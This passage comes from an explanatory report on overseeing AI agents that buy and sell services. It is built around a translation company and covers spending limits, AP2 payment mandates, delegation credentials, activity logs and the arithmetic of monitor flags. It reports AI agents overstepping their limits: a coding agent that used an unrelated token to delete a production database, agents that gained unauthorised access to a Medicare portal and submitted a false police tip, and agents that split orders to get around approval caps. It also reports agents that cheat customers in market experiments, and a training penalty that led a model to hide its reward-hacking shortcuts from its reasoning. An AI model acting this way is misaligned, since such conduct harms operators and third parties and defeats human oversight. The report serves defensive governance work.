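Human sellers became more honest with each rule, and more honest still with both. GPT-5.1 sellers hardly changed, apart from a modest improvement under reputation when they had no stated objective. One sentence about fairness improved their behavior far more than either rule did, but sellers given that sentence often overtreated small problems and earned less than their customers.

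The effect on the market as a whole was harder to predict. The human markets achieved 13% of the possible gains from trade with neither rule and 34% with verifiability. For GPT-5.1 with no stated objective, verifiability cut the figure from 47% to 9%. Reputation raised that agent's result to 78%, but for sellers told to maximise their own payoff, it cut the result from 50% to 19%.

The buyers' behaviour explains some of this. Under verifiability, a seller who charges $3 for the cheap treatment and $7 for the expensive one earns $1 either way and has no reason to give the wrong one. A careful buyer should look for such prices, but the GPT-5.1 buyers looked mainly for low ones. Against self-interested sellers, they pushed the price of the expensive treatment below its $6 cost, so sellers lost money if they treated a big problem honestly. The translation company's buying agent could do the same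 by always taking the lowest quote. If a careful patent translation costs a seller $60 to produce, a penalty of a few dollars won't make it worth delivering for $50.

These markets used one model, and buyers could respond to cheating only by going elsewhere. They could not demand a refund or claim a deposit, so the markets did not test whether a deposit would have changed the sellers' behaviour or how large it would have to be.

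### Why both sets of findings can hold

Promised money did nothing in some experiments, while payoffs mattered in others. One possible reason is that the experiments differed in what limited the agent. A model that miscounts the zeros in a grid has usually not chosen to miscount them, so offering it 50 cents does not help it count. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model is capable of both actions, so its behavior depends only on which one it chooses. Rewards can make the most difference when the agent could do better but has some reason not to.

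The studies also differ in the goal they gave the models. The Bergamo prompts already told models to solve each task as accurately as possible, and that was still the best thing to do when they were offered money. In CoopEval, the goal was to collect points, and adding a contract changed which action collected the most.

This would also explain why the sentence about fairness changed GPT-5.1's behaviour so much. The sentence promised no reward, but it gave the model a different goal. The same explanation fits Anchor, the agent that kept offending despite sanctions because its profile told it to create conflict. None of these experiments varied both the goal and the scope for choice in the same agent, so the explanation is only a hypothesis that fits the results. The goal does not always have to be explicit. GPT-5.1 cheated almost as much with no stated objective as when told to maximise its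 own payoff, perhaps because a game with prices and profits implies one.

The translation company's penalties therefore reach a seller's agent mainly through instructions that the operator writes and the company cannot see. If the operator has told the agent to protect its income, the threat of losing $50 may deter careless work. But the same instruction gives the agent a reason to cheat when it is unlikely to be caught, and tests of agents under pressure to make a profit have found contract breaches of this kind. If the operator has told the agent only to translate accurately, the penalty may not affect the agent's behavior. In both cases the operator loses the money and can change the model or the instructions, so the operator is the safer target for penalties.

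### Penalties during training

Training can change an agent's behaviour without promising it anything. In reinforcement learning, a scoring system grades a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Penalties applied this way do change behaviour, but they discourage whatever the scoring system can detect, which may not be what the trainer intended.

Google demonstrated this by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty meant to discourage reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task as intended) also applied to the model's written reasoning. The figures are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

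During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but the shortcuts did not become rarer. Features of the model's solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought its conduct was improving.

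In a comparable run where the scoring system no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning shortcuts, but weaker evidence that it made the model take more of them, since shortcuts can become more common during training for other reasons. The run was also small and not part of any product, so the size of the effect may differ in other models.

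An operator could make the same mistake with a translation agent. Suppose the agent adds notes such as "not sure about this clause", customers complain about them, and the operator trains the agent on a score that falls with each note. The agent may learn to leave out the notes without translating the clauses any better. It would be safer to penalize errors that a reviewer has confirmed, but not admissions of doubt. A buyer's rejection of a job affects the model only if someone collects it and uses it in training, which a seller renting the model from a large developer may be unable to do.

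### A test for your own agent

A company can find out whether its own agent responds to rewards, because it controls the agent's instructions and budget. The translation company could test its buying agent on inspecting finished translations, which the agent can do carefully or carelessly. The test below adapts Su's advice to assign tasks at random, change one thing at a time and verify the results independently. It adds a comparison to separate the effect of an incentive from that of better equipment.

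1. Prepare at least 80 translations, some with a planted error, that are hard enough for the agent to misjudge about 40% of them. Leave it enough tokens to read each one twice, since an agent without room to try harder can't show that it would.
2. Run the agent on all of them with its usual instructions.
3. Run it again with one added sentence that promises a bonus for each correct decision and a penalty for each mistake. Do nothing to carry out the promise.
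4. Run it a third time with a real consequence. Give the agent a budget for second opinions from another model, increase the budget after each correct decision and cut it after each mistake. Explain the rule, and show the agent its balance and last result before every job. Work in short series of about ten jobs, each starting from the same balance, so that one early mistake does not affect all the rest.
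5. Run it a fourth time with exactly the same budgets, job by job, as in the third run, regardless of how well the agent does. Do not mention any rule.
6. Have someone who does not know which run a decision came from mark it right or wrong. Record how many tokens the agent used and how often it claimed to have checked something that it had not.

If the promise alone improves the results, the agent is sensitive to wording, and the company should repeat the test after every model update because the effect depends only on that wording and an update could remove it. If the third run does better than the fourth, the agent is responding to the incentive. If the third and fourth runs do equally well and both do better than the first, the second opinions caused the improvement, and the company can simply pay for them. If nothing makes a difference, the company should rely on clear instructions and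 firm limits for the agent, and direct its rewards and penalties at people.

Eighty jobs per run give about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 40% to 20%. Detecting a fall from 10% to 5% takes around 430 jobs per run, and a fall from 2% to 1% takes around 2,300, so the test should use difficult material rather than a typical month's orders. The first run is also worth repeating with a different objective, such as "accept only accurate work" instead of "keep costs low". Erlei and Meub's results suggest that changing the objective could matter more than any reward.

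The company cannot run this test on its sellers' agents, but it can test the sellers who operate them. It could offer a randomly chosen half of its sellers a bonus for each translation that passes its check, put the offer in the contract, where a person will read it, and compare the two halves after a month or two. The number of sellers matters more than the number of jobs, because each seller makes one decision about which model to run. If ten sellers do all 1,000 monthly jobs, the company is comparing five sellers with five, and one seller's change of model could decide the result.

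## Limiting what the agent may do

An operator is penalized only after something has gone wrong, and the penalty may not affect the running agent at all. A *delegation limit* restricts what the agent may do, for example through a spending cap, a list of allowed tools or an expiry date. It works the same way whatever the agent's goals are. A payment system that refuses every order above $50 will refuse a larger one whether the agent placed it because of a mistake, a bad instruction or a stranger's trick.

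The translation company could write down most of its limits for the agent in a morning, but enforcing them is harder, as a small software firm found in April 2026.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software to car-rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depended on, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and its task concerned only the staging environment, a separate copy for testing. According to a news report in the same catalogue, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and, instead of asking for help, set out to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It searched the code and found an API token (in effect, a password for software) in a file unrelated to its task.

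In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane (posting as lifeof_jer), said that the deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS had created the token for routine work on domain names. In a passage that Readwise reproduces, Crane wrote that the firm would never have stored the token if it had known what else the token could do. Crane also said that the backups disappeared with the volume and that the newest one PocketOS could recover was three months old.

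Railway later recovered the data. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab disagrees with Crane about the backups, saying they only looked unavailable, but largely supports Crane's description of the limits on the agent. The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway also offered tokens that covered a single project or environment, but its interface did not make the choice obvious. Customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made in Railway's dashboard, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately.

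This weakness can cause data loss even without an AI agent. Eleven days earlier, in *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's help forum, a customer reported deleting the wrong production volume through the same API call. A Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that such deletions were immediate and permanent. Railway added the 48-hour delay to the API after the PocketOS incident. A token confined to staging would have prevented the loss, and requiring a person's approval might have done so too. A delay, or backups that the same command couldn't delete, would have made the loss easy to repair.

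### Why instructions are not enough

PocketOS's agent had safety rules. Crane reports that when asked afterwards for an explanation, the agent listed the specific rules it had violated. A model's account of its own conduct is weak evidence of why it acted, but the episode does show that an agent can break a written rule. A rule in a prompt only influences what the model does next, as the rest of the text does. It may work 99 times in 100, and the buyer would need thousands of test runs to show that it works much more reliably than that.

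Someone can also influence the model by hiding an instruction in material that the agent will read, which is called a *prompt injection*. For example, a seller could end a finished translation with a line telling the buying agent to order 500 more. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, which describes a Google scheme for signed purchase authorisations, assumes that nobody can currently prevent such attacks, and so treats every language model in a transaction as a potential attacker. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, likewise expect safeguards inside the model to be inadequate as agents gain access to infrastructure.

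The alternative is to put an ordinary program between the agent and the money. The agent proposes an order, and the program checks the seller, the price, the date and the total spent so far, then pays or refuses. Only the program holds the payment credential, so the agent can't misuse it. Because the program contains no language model, it produces the same result for the same order every time, and the company can test it fully before relying on it.

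This protection fails if the agent can take the same action another way. Railway's 48-hour delay was this kind of limit, and the agent got past it by using the API. The program can also check only what it can measure. It can reject an order for $51 but cannot tell whether a seller's sample reads well, so the company still needs instructions for matters of judgement.

### Choosing how tight each limit should be

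Tomašev and colleagues list eleven features of a task that affect how it should be delegated. These include reversibility and verifiability, discussed earlier, and *criticality*, the severity of the consequences if the work goes wrong. They would give an agent standing permissions for routine work that is easy to undo and does little harm when it fails. For high-stakes work, they would grant access only for the duration of the task and, where appropriate, only after a person approves.

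They set no thresholds, so a buyer has to turn the features into settings. Reversibility is the best guide to where a person should step in, because approval matters most just before an action that nobody can undo. Verifiability should determine how many orders the agent may place before somebody checks the results. Criticality affects nearly every setting, including which sellers are eligible. For the translation company, the settings might look like this.

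| Limit | Page for a website | Medicine label |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed actions | Order, receive and publish | Order and receive only |
| Counterparties | Any seller that passed the company's test | Two named specialists |
| Price per order | Up to $50 | Up to $200 |
| Unchecked orders at one time | 50 | 1 |
| Data access | Read that page | Read the label text, but not the rest of the product file |
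| Expiry | End of the month | 48 hours |
| Human approval | None | Before anyone prints the label |

The price cap is higher for the medicine label, even though every other limit is stricter. A wrong dose could cost far more than $200, and a low cap would push the agent towards careless sellers.

### The largest loss before anyone intervenes

A cap on each order limits the size of each mistake but not the total loss. Suppose the buying agent malfunctions at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody notices until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later. If it can place an order every ten seconds, it could place 22,680 orders, and with a cap of $50 per order it could lose up to $1,134,000.

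If each order is capped at *c*, the agent can place at most *r* orders an hour, and someone steps in after *T* hours, the agent can spend no more than *c* × *r* × *T*. If a daily or monthly cap on total spending is lower than that, it becomes the limit instead. The table adds such caps one at a time.

| Limits in force | Most the agent can spend over the weekend |
|---|---|
| $50 per order | $1,134,000 |
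| Also $50,000 per calendar month | $50,000, or $100,000 if a new month begins |
| Also $3,000 per day | $12,000 |
| Also no orders on Saturday or Sunday | $6,000 |

The monthly cap matches the company's normal spending, yet the malfunctioning agent could use it up in less than three hours. It is easy to overlook that the agent gets a second budget when a new month begins, which a cap on any 30 consecutive days would prevent. The daily cap allows 60 orders, compared with about 48 on a typical working day. It would let the agent spend $12,000 over the weekend because the 63 hours fall on four calendar dates.

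An agent can get around a per-order cap by splitting an order. Suppose the company requires approval for anything above $50 and needs a long contract translated for $600. The agent can divide the contract into 12 parts and place 12 orders of $50 without approval. It may not intend to deceive anyone, because splitting is an obvious way to finish a job after the payment system refuses the full order. The company can catch this by adding up the orders for each document and the week's orders from each seller. A per-seller cap fails if one operator runs 20 seller identities, which is one reason to want credentials that identify who an agent acts for.

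The program that enforces the caps should add each order to the spending total when the agent places it, because orders billed at the end of the month could otherwise go uncounted for weeks. It should also keep one total for the whole company, since ten copies of the buying agent with separate budgets of $50,000 could spend $500,000.

All these figures measure money spent on orders. An agent can send a confidential contract to a stranger as part of a single $50 order, and no spending cap makes that less likely, so limits on data access matter as much as limits on spending.

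### Raising and lowering authority

Tomašev and colleagues propose *graduated authority*. An agent that has earned little trust works under mandatory oversight and a low cap on the value of each transaction, while one with a strong reputation works with minimal intervention. If an agent's reputation suddenly drops, or monitoring flags suspicious behaviour, an automatic cut-off cancels its permissions.

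The translation company could let a new seller hold ten unchecked orders at a time, putting $500 at risk. After 60 independent jobs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the seller's failure rate is about 5%, and the company might allow 20 unchecked orders. After 300 such jobs, the bound is about 1%, and a limit of 50 orders might be reasonable. But a dishonest seller has a reason to behave well until the limit is high enough to be worth exploiting.

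Hu and Rong disagree with this approach when the stakes are high, because they would never waive a safeguard on the basis of a good reputation. The company can accept part of each view. It can order more web pages from a seller as the seller's record grows, because the most it can lose on them is small and known. But a person should still approve medicine labels, however good the record, because one failure could outweigh hundreds of good jobs.

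### When one agent hires another

Tomašev and colleagues use a term from management theory, the *zone of indifference*, to describe what can happen when a seller agent subcontracts part of a job. The zone is the range of instructions a worker carries out without thinking critically about them. For current models, safety training and system instructions set its limits, and the model complies with any request within them.

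In a chain of agents, a wide zone lets small misunderstandings pass from one agent to the next. Suppose the company asks for an affordable translation of a patient leaflet. The buying agent asks a seller for "a quick, low-cost translation", and the seller asks a subcontractor for "the gist in Spanish". Each request is harmless by itself, but a translation of the gist could leave out a warning about dosage. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice when a permitted request is ambiguous enough to question or to refer to a person. They do not test whether agents can do this, and there is reason to doubt it, because most agents in Rabanser and colleagues' airline tests could not tell their good work from their bad. It would be safer for the company's own software to label the leaflet "medical" at the start and block the release of any translation until a person has approved it.

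An agent that hires another should also pass on only the permissions that the smaller job requires. The company might give its buying agent $50,000 a month and read access to every document awaiting translation. The buying agent would give a seller $50, one contract and 48 hours. The seller would give a subcontractor $20, one chapter, 24 hours and no right to hire anyone else. An attacker who took control of the subcontractor could then reach only that chapter and spend at most $20.

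Tomašev and colleagues suggest limiting what an agent may do with tokens that carry their own restrictions. Any holder can add a restriction before passing the token on, but cannot remove an earlier one. The method suits permissions such as "read this folder only". It works less well for money, because a seller with a $50 budget could give three subcontractors $20 each. Each could stay within its limit while together they spent $60, so the system still needs a single running total. An expiry date on a token stops the subcontractor from opening the chapter again, but does not erase a copy it has already made.

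When a chain of subcontractors is long, the company cannot inspect the ones it has never heard of. Tomašev and colleagues propose *liability firebreaks*, points fixed in advance at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. Nobody can sue software, so under the first option the agent's operator accepts the liability, perhaps with insurance. If the operator refuses, the company has a good reason to forbid subcontracting.

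### Signed purchase authorisations in AP2

The limits described so far are inside the buyer's own systems, where a seller can't see them. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) puts limits into signed documents that other parties can check. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. The latest version in its documentation, 0.2, added support for purchases made while no person is present. Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained* dates that version to April 2026. Google's public code samples use mock payment providers, so they don't move real money.

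AP2 calls its signed authorisations *mandates*. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and from whom, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. Either kind of mandate is *open* while it states only general conditions and *closed* once it refers to a particular order. A purchase with no person present goes as follows.

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate. The conditions can include a price range, a total budget, a list of permitted sellers, a number of repeat payments and a range of dates.
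2. A screen run by ordinary code, with no language model involved, shows the conditions to a person. The person confirms them, for instance with a fingerprint, and the software signs both mandates. Each names a cryptographic key that belongs to the agent, so that a thief cannot use a stolen copy.
3. The agent agrees an order with a merchant, and the merchant signs the list of goods and the price.
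4. The agent signs closed mandates for that order. A digital fingerprint ties them to the merchant's signed list, and another ties them to the open mandates.
5. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment mandates against the person's conditions and releases a payment token for this purchase.
6. The merchant checks the checkout mandates, and its payment processor checks the payment. Both return signed receipts.

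AP2's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires all these checks to run in ordinary code, even if the merchant also uses an agent. If the checking software does not recognise a condition's type, the check must fail.

The merchant can therefore verify that the mandates are genuine, that this agent was entitled to use them, and that the order meets the conditions it has seen. It sees only the conditions relevant to its own order, so one translation seller need not learn who else is on the company's list. To show that a person approved, either the person signs with a credential from an outside body, or the agent's provider signs after obtaining consent. In the second case, the merchant has to trust the provider.

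A set of mandates can be valid even if the translation was poor or the agent chose badly. For example, an injected instruction could steer the agent to the worst seller on the list at the highest permitted price. AP2 relies on the conditions to limit the damage. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the scheme has no escrow, no milestone payments and no built-in way to recover money after a bad job. The current specification doesn't cover passing a mandate from one agent to another or the procedure for settling disputes, although the mandates and receipts can serve as evidence. The card industry's side of the system is also incomplete. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October that EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, was still developing a way to share what a consumer had authorised an agent to do.

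An agent might also use one open mandate to approve several orders at once. AP2 forbids this and allows credential providers to reject overlapping orders, but does not require them to. One passage in the documentation makes the "non-deterministic portion" of the shopping agent, meaning the language model, responsible for preventing it. This looks like a drafting error, since it contradicts the rule that checks run in ordinary code. A company that adopts AP2 should put the check in code.

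The translation company could set a maximum of $50 per payment, a budget of $50,000, a limit of 1,000 payments and an expiry date at the end of the month. AP2 defines the maximum payment in cents, so $50 is entered as 5000, but the documentation's example of a budget, 1000.00, appears to be in dollars. If the company entered its $50,000 budget in cents, it might authorise $5 million.

AP2's limits on what an agent may buy also fit this company's purchases imperfectly. A payment mandate can cover repeated payments, but a checkout mandate that lists permitted items cannot cover several orders. The list also identifies items by product number, which suits existing products such as shoes better than translations of documents that have not been written yet. If the company left out the list, the mandate would no longer restrict what the agent buys.

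### What limits cost

Every limit blocks some useful work. A $50 cap, for example, rules out a careful patent translation that costs $60. Human approval avoids this but takes someone's time. At two minutes each, 1,000 orders a month take about 33 hours to approve. A proper review takes ten minutes, which at $40 an hour costs $6.67, more than the $5 a seller could save by cheating on the job.

Tomašev and colleagues also warn that people who receive too many approval requests will start approving them by habit, and may then take the blame for decisions they never really controlled. They base this on research on automation and false alarms and do not measure it for agents, so how many requests a person can handle is unknown. They propose letting routine work through and demanding more of the reviewer, such as a written reason, when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. If only 30 orders a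 month need approval, a reviewer can spend ten minutes on each and finish in five hours.

The company can test whether its reviewers read the orders by occasionally inserting a fake one that breaks a rule. If they refuse all of 30 such orders, the 95% upper bound on the share they would miss is about 10%. The company should also log the orders its payment program refuses, because a cap that mostly blocks sensible orders is too low. Staff who keep running into a bad limit will be tempted to give the agent a broader credential to stop the errors. PocketOS's token was created more innocently, but according to Abdelwahab, the easiest way to create it in Railway's interface also gave it more access than the work required.

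## Identifying the agent, keeping records and monitoring

A spending cap limits a loss but does not show who caused it or that it has happened. Suppose a translation company's buying agent orders a patient leaflet from a seller's agent, which returns it without the dosage warning, and a pharmacist notices three months later. The company has to find the operator of the seller's agent. The company's lawyers will ask whether the buying agent had permission to send medical work to that seller. The operator will ask which company placed the order, and both sides will want to know which model and instructions produced the text.

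An identity that supports accountability links the operator, the principal, the version of the model and its configuration, and the authority the principal gave. If the operator is missing, the buyer has nobody to bill. If the principal is missing, a seller can't tell a real order from an impostor's. Without a record of authority, the principal can later deny having allowed the order. The version is the easiest to forget, but without it the buyer can't tell whether its old test results still apply.

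### Delegation credentials

Many agents have no identity of their own. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes agents that impersonate their users, for example by operating a web browser, so that the website cannot distinguish the agent's actions from the person's. Agents lack their own identities partly because OAuth 2.0, the usual protocol for letting one program use a person's account on another, assumes that the person is present to consent and that permission is passed on only once. According to *AI Identity* (2026), firms that apply OAuth unchanged to agents either let the agent reuse the person's token or give it a broad, permanent key. PocketOS's agent, for example, found a key that gave much too broad access.

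The usual remedy is a token that names both the person who delegated the authority and the agent using it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) develops a fuller version based on OAuth and on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that lets a website confirm who a user is. If the translation company adopted this design, an order would go as follows.

1. An employee signs in with an identity provider, which issues a token describing the employee. Ordinary logins already work this way.
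2. The employee registers the buying agent with the provider. A second token gives the agent a unique identifier and can list its model, abilities and known limitations.
3. The employee signs a third token, the *delegation token*. It refers to the other two by their digital fingerprints and states what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where to check whether the employee has cancelled it. It can also include an address for audit records.
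4. The agent presents the tokens to a seller. The seller's software checks the signatures, the references, the scope and the expiry date before it accepts the order.

The seller's agent should present the same kind of credentials in return. South and colleagues give the example of a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent settling a claim, where an impostor on either side could commit fraud.

The list of limitations can also prevent honest mistakes. In another of their examples, a doctor uses a text-only agent on a medical portal. The agent can't process a specialist's video recording, the doctor overlooks the agent's standard caveat, and the diagnosis doesn't account for the video. If the agent's token had listed the limitation, the portal could have asked a person to watch the recording. Similarly, a translation seller could declare that its agent doesn't read text inside images, where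 a leaflet's warning might appear.

The signatures in these credentials show that somebody with access to the employee's account approved the permissions, but not that the model named in the agent's token is the one doing the work. A seller could therefore register an expensive model and run a cheap one. Proving which program ran requires further evidence, such as an attestation from a secure chip. The design also allows the first token to be backed by only an email account, which isn't enough for a buyer to recover money from a seller. For sellers who are strangers, the company should ask for a registered business or a verified legal name.

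*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the broader term *agent identifier* for a marker on an agent's output that shows an agent was involved. Its designer must decide which outputs carry it, who can see it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only shows that some agent was involved. The translation company might attach a unique identifier to every order, visible to the seller and the payment provider, and put a general notice of machine translation on its web pages. Chan and colleagues would also link the identifier to an *agent card* with details such as test results, past incidents, available tools and the people responsible. A regulator who receives a complaint about a scam could then look up the card and ask whoever runs the agent to investigate it or shut it down.

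Only some of this is in use. OAuth and OpenID Connect are widespread, and existing standards can produce a token with two names. AP2's signed mandates have a published specification. But firms have no standard format for recording a chain of delegation. *AI Identity* reports that a NIST project regards this gap as blocking adoption by large firms. The translation company can therefore identify the sellers it deals with directly, but must rely on contract terms to learn about their subcontractors. Public registries such as those defined by the Ethereum standard ERC-8004 can give an agent a lasting identifier, which is mainly useful for building a reputation.

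### A log that a stranger can follow

Agents are easier to supervise than people in one respect. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design them to record their activities automatically and in detail, although their speed and scale defeat traditional monitoring. Chan and colleagues define an activity log as a record of certain inputs and outputs, which may also cover changes to the agent itself. To let an outsider reconstruct a single order, the log must contain the following.

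| Contents | Example | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The employee's request, the source text, the seller's messages | Whether the agent misread a request or followed a hidden instruction |
| Tool calls and results | An order to seller 14 for $50, and the payment system's reply | What the agent did, whatever it later reported |
| Approvals | The name of the approver and a copy of what the screen showed | Whether a person knew about the risk |
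| Versions | The model, instructions, tools and spending rules in force | Whether anything had changed since the last test |
| Times | The start and end of each step, in one time zone | The order of events across both parties' records |
| Links | The delegation token, the order number, any subcontractor | Who hired whom |
| Protection against editing | A fingerprint of the previous entry | Whether somebody changed the log afterwards |

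The log has to include the agent's output, because running the same request again may produce something different. The software around the agent should write the log, and the agent should not have permission to change or delete it. An agent's own explanation, like the one PocketOS's agent gave, does not replace the log.

Each log entry stores the fingerprint of the one before it, so if someone edits an entry from March, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The operator could hide the edit by rebuilding every later entry, so it should send the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as the buyer, every day. Even then, the log can't reveal an event that the operator never recorded, so an investigator also needs a log from somebody else. Chan and colleagues suggest that the providers of an agent's tools keep their own records. The translation company's payment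 provider, for example, will have an entry for every order that cost money, even if the agent's log omits it.

A second log may not exist if a seller runs a downloadable model on its own computer. The company can still require the seller to keep records, but it has no independent way to check them.

The company can easily test whether its logs are good enough by picking an order at random once a month and giving the log to an employee who had nothing to do with that order. If the employee can't work out who authorised the order, what the agent sent and which version it was running, a court won't be able to either.

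### What a monitor's flags are worth

A log helps only if someone reads it. Monitoring means watching actions as they happen to stop or flag some of them. Chan and colleagues think it works best for clear violations, such as leaking sensitive information or using a forbidden tool, because the monitor has to decide immediately. A monitor can also look for unusual patterns across several agents or orders.

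The translation company's payment program already refuses orders that break a fixed rule. A monitor would look for orders that satisfy every rule but still seem wrong, such as a second translation of the same page or a job that no employee requested. Suppose 1% of the 1,000 monthly orders are improper in this way, and the monitor catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the proper orders.

- Of the 10 improper orders, it flags 9 and misses 1.
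- Of the 990 proper orders, it flags 49.5 on average.
- It therefore raises about 59 flags a month, of which 9 (15%) are right.

Most of the flags are wrong because proper orders outnumber improper ones 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on proper orders produces many false alarms. In general, if a share *p* of orders is improper, and the monitor flags a share *d* of improper orders and a share *f* of proper ones, the share of flags that are correct is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The table changes one number at a time.

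| Change | Flags a month | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 9 | 15% |
| The monitor catches every improper order | 60 | 10 | 17% |
| It wrongly flags 1% of proper orders instead of 5% | 19 | 9 | 48% |
| 10% of orders are improper instead of 1% | 135 | 90 | 67% |
| 0.1% of orders are improper instead of 1% | 51 | 0.9 | 2% |

Reducing false alarms helps the reviewer far more than catching the last improper order. In the bottom row, the company has improved its buying agent until only one order in a thousand is improper, but the reviewer still receives about 51 flags a month, nearly all of them false alarms.

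Reviewing 59 flags at ten minutes each takes about ten hours a month. At $40 an hour, that costs $390, or $43 for each improper order caught. Reviewing all 1,000 orders would take 167 hours and cost about $667 for each improper order caught. The monitor is much cheaper, but it barely pays for itself if an improper order wastes only $50. It is well worth the cost if the order would have sent a confidential contract to the wrong person. The company should also allow for busy months, since the number of flags will usually vary between about 44 and 73 by chance.

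These costs assume that the reviewer gets every flag right. The company can check this by planting improper orders, as it can for approvals. Planted orders are also the only quick way to estimate the monitor's catch rate, because nobody sees the improper orders it misses. If the monitor catches 54 of 60 planted orders, its true catch rate is probably between 80% and 96%. The company can also audit a random sample of unflagged orders, but this is slower.

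If the company automatically blocked every flagged order, it would stop 9 improper orders and about 50 proper ones each month. This is worthwhile only if an improper order does more than 5.5 times as much damage as blocking a proper one (49.5 ÷ 9). For example, if a wrongly blocked order causes $10 of delay, an improper order must do more than $55 of damage to justify blocking. That rules out automatic blocking for most web pages but justifies it for confidential documents. A flag should never lead directly to a financial penalty, because about 85% of those penalties would fall on proper orders.

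Chan and colleagues suggest pausing a flagged action until the user confirms it, as banks do with suspicious payments. This suits orders that can wait a few hours. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a stricter rule that Anthropic uses when testing its own models. A monitor looks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm does little more than interrupt a test, while a missed escape could harm an outsider.

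A second monitor can reduce the number of flags that reach a person. If it examined the company's 59 flags, kept 90% of the right ones and cleared 80% of the wrong ones, the reviewer would receive 18 flags, about 8 of them right. The company would also miss roughly one more improper order each month. It could miss more if both monitors use the same model, since they may then have the same blind spots.

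### Months between an action and its discovery

An incident from 2026 shows how long an agent's action can go unnoticed, even when a leading AI developer runs the agent. On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), citing TechCrunch, says that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the submission, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

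The police had not known about the tip. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases as having minimal real-world impact. Anthropic responded with an investigation, and *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

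The second incident involved an OpenAI agent and a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from emails and messages that the government released to parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent, which has been asked to research medical spending, breaches the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
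| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach after a retrospective review | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the responsible agency, Services Australia, at an address for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email during a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

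Better monitoring could have shortened only the first 54 days. For the next 29 days, OpenAI had documented the breach but had not told the agency, a delay that a duty to report would address. The Australian government now plans a regulator that could penalize AI companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly". The last five days depended on how quickly the agency read its mail and checked the claim. The translation company could write a deadline of two working days into its sellers' contracts, name an address for reports, and occasionally send a test message to check that someone answers.

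In both cases the operator made the discovery and told the affected organisation. Two cases can't show how often that happens, since an organisation that catches an agent itself may never publicise it. The operators also had an advantage, because each had developed the model and could search its own records. A small translation seller that rents a model may keep none. A fault in the buying agent that lasted 88 days could affect about 2,900 orders worth $145,000.

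Searches of old records can also miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them. The fourth, which dated from January, was in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. Anthropic found that set in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

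Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million (1.9%) for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. One person spending ten minutes on each would have needed more than 750 years of full-time work. The larger search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The original mistake was incomplete coverage, which a small company can also have. Before it trusts a monitor, it should list every place where its agents run and check that each one sends its records to the monitor.

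### What records cost in privacy

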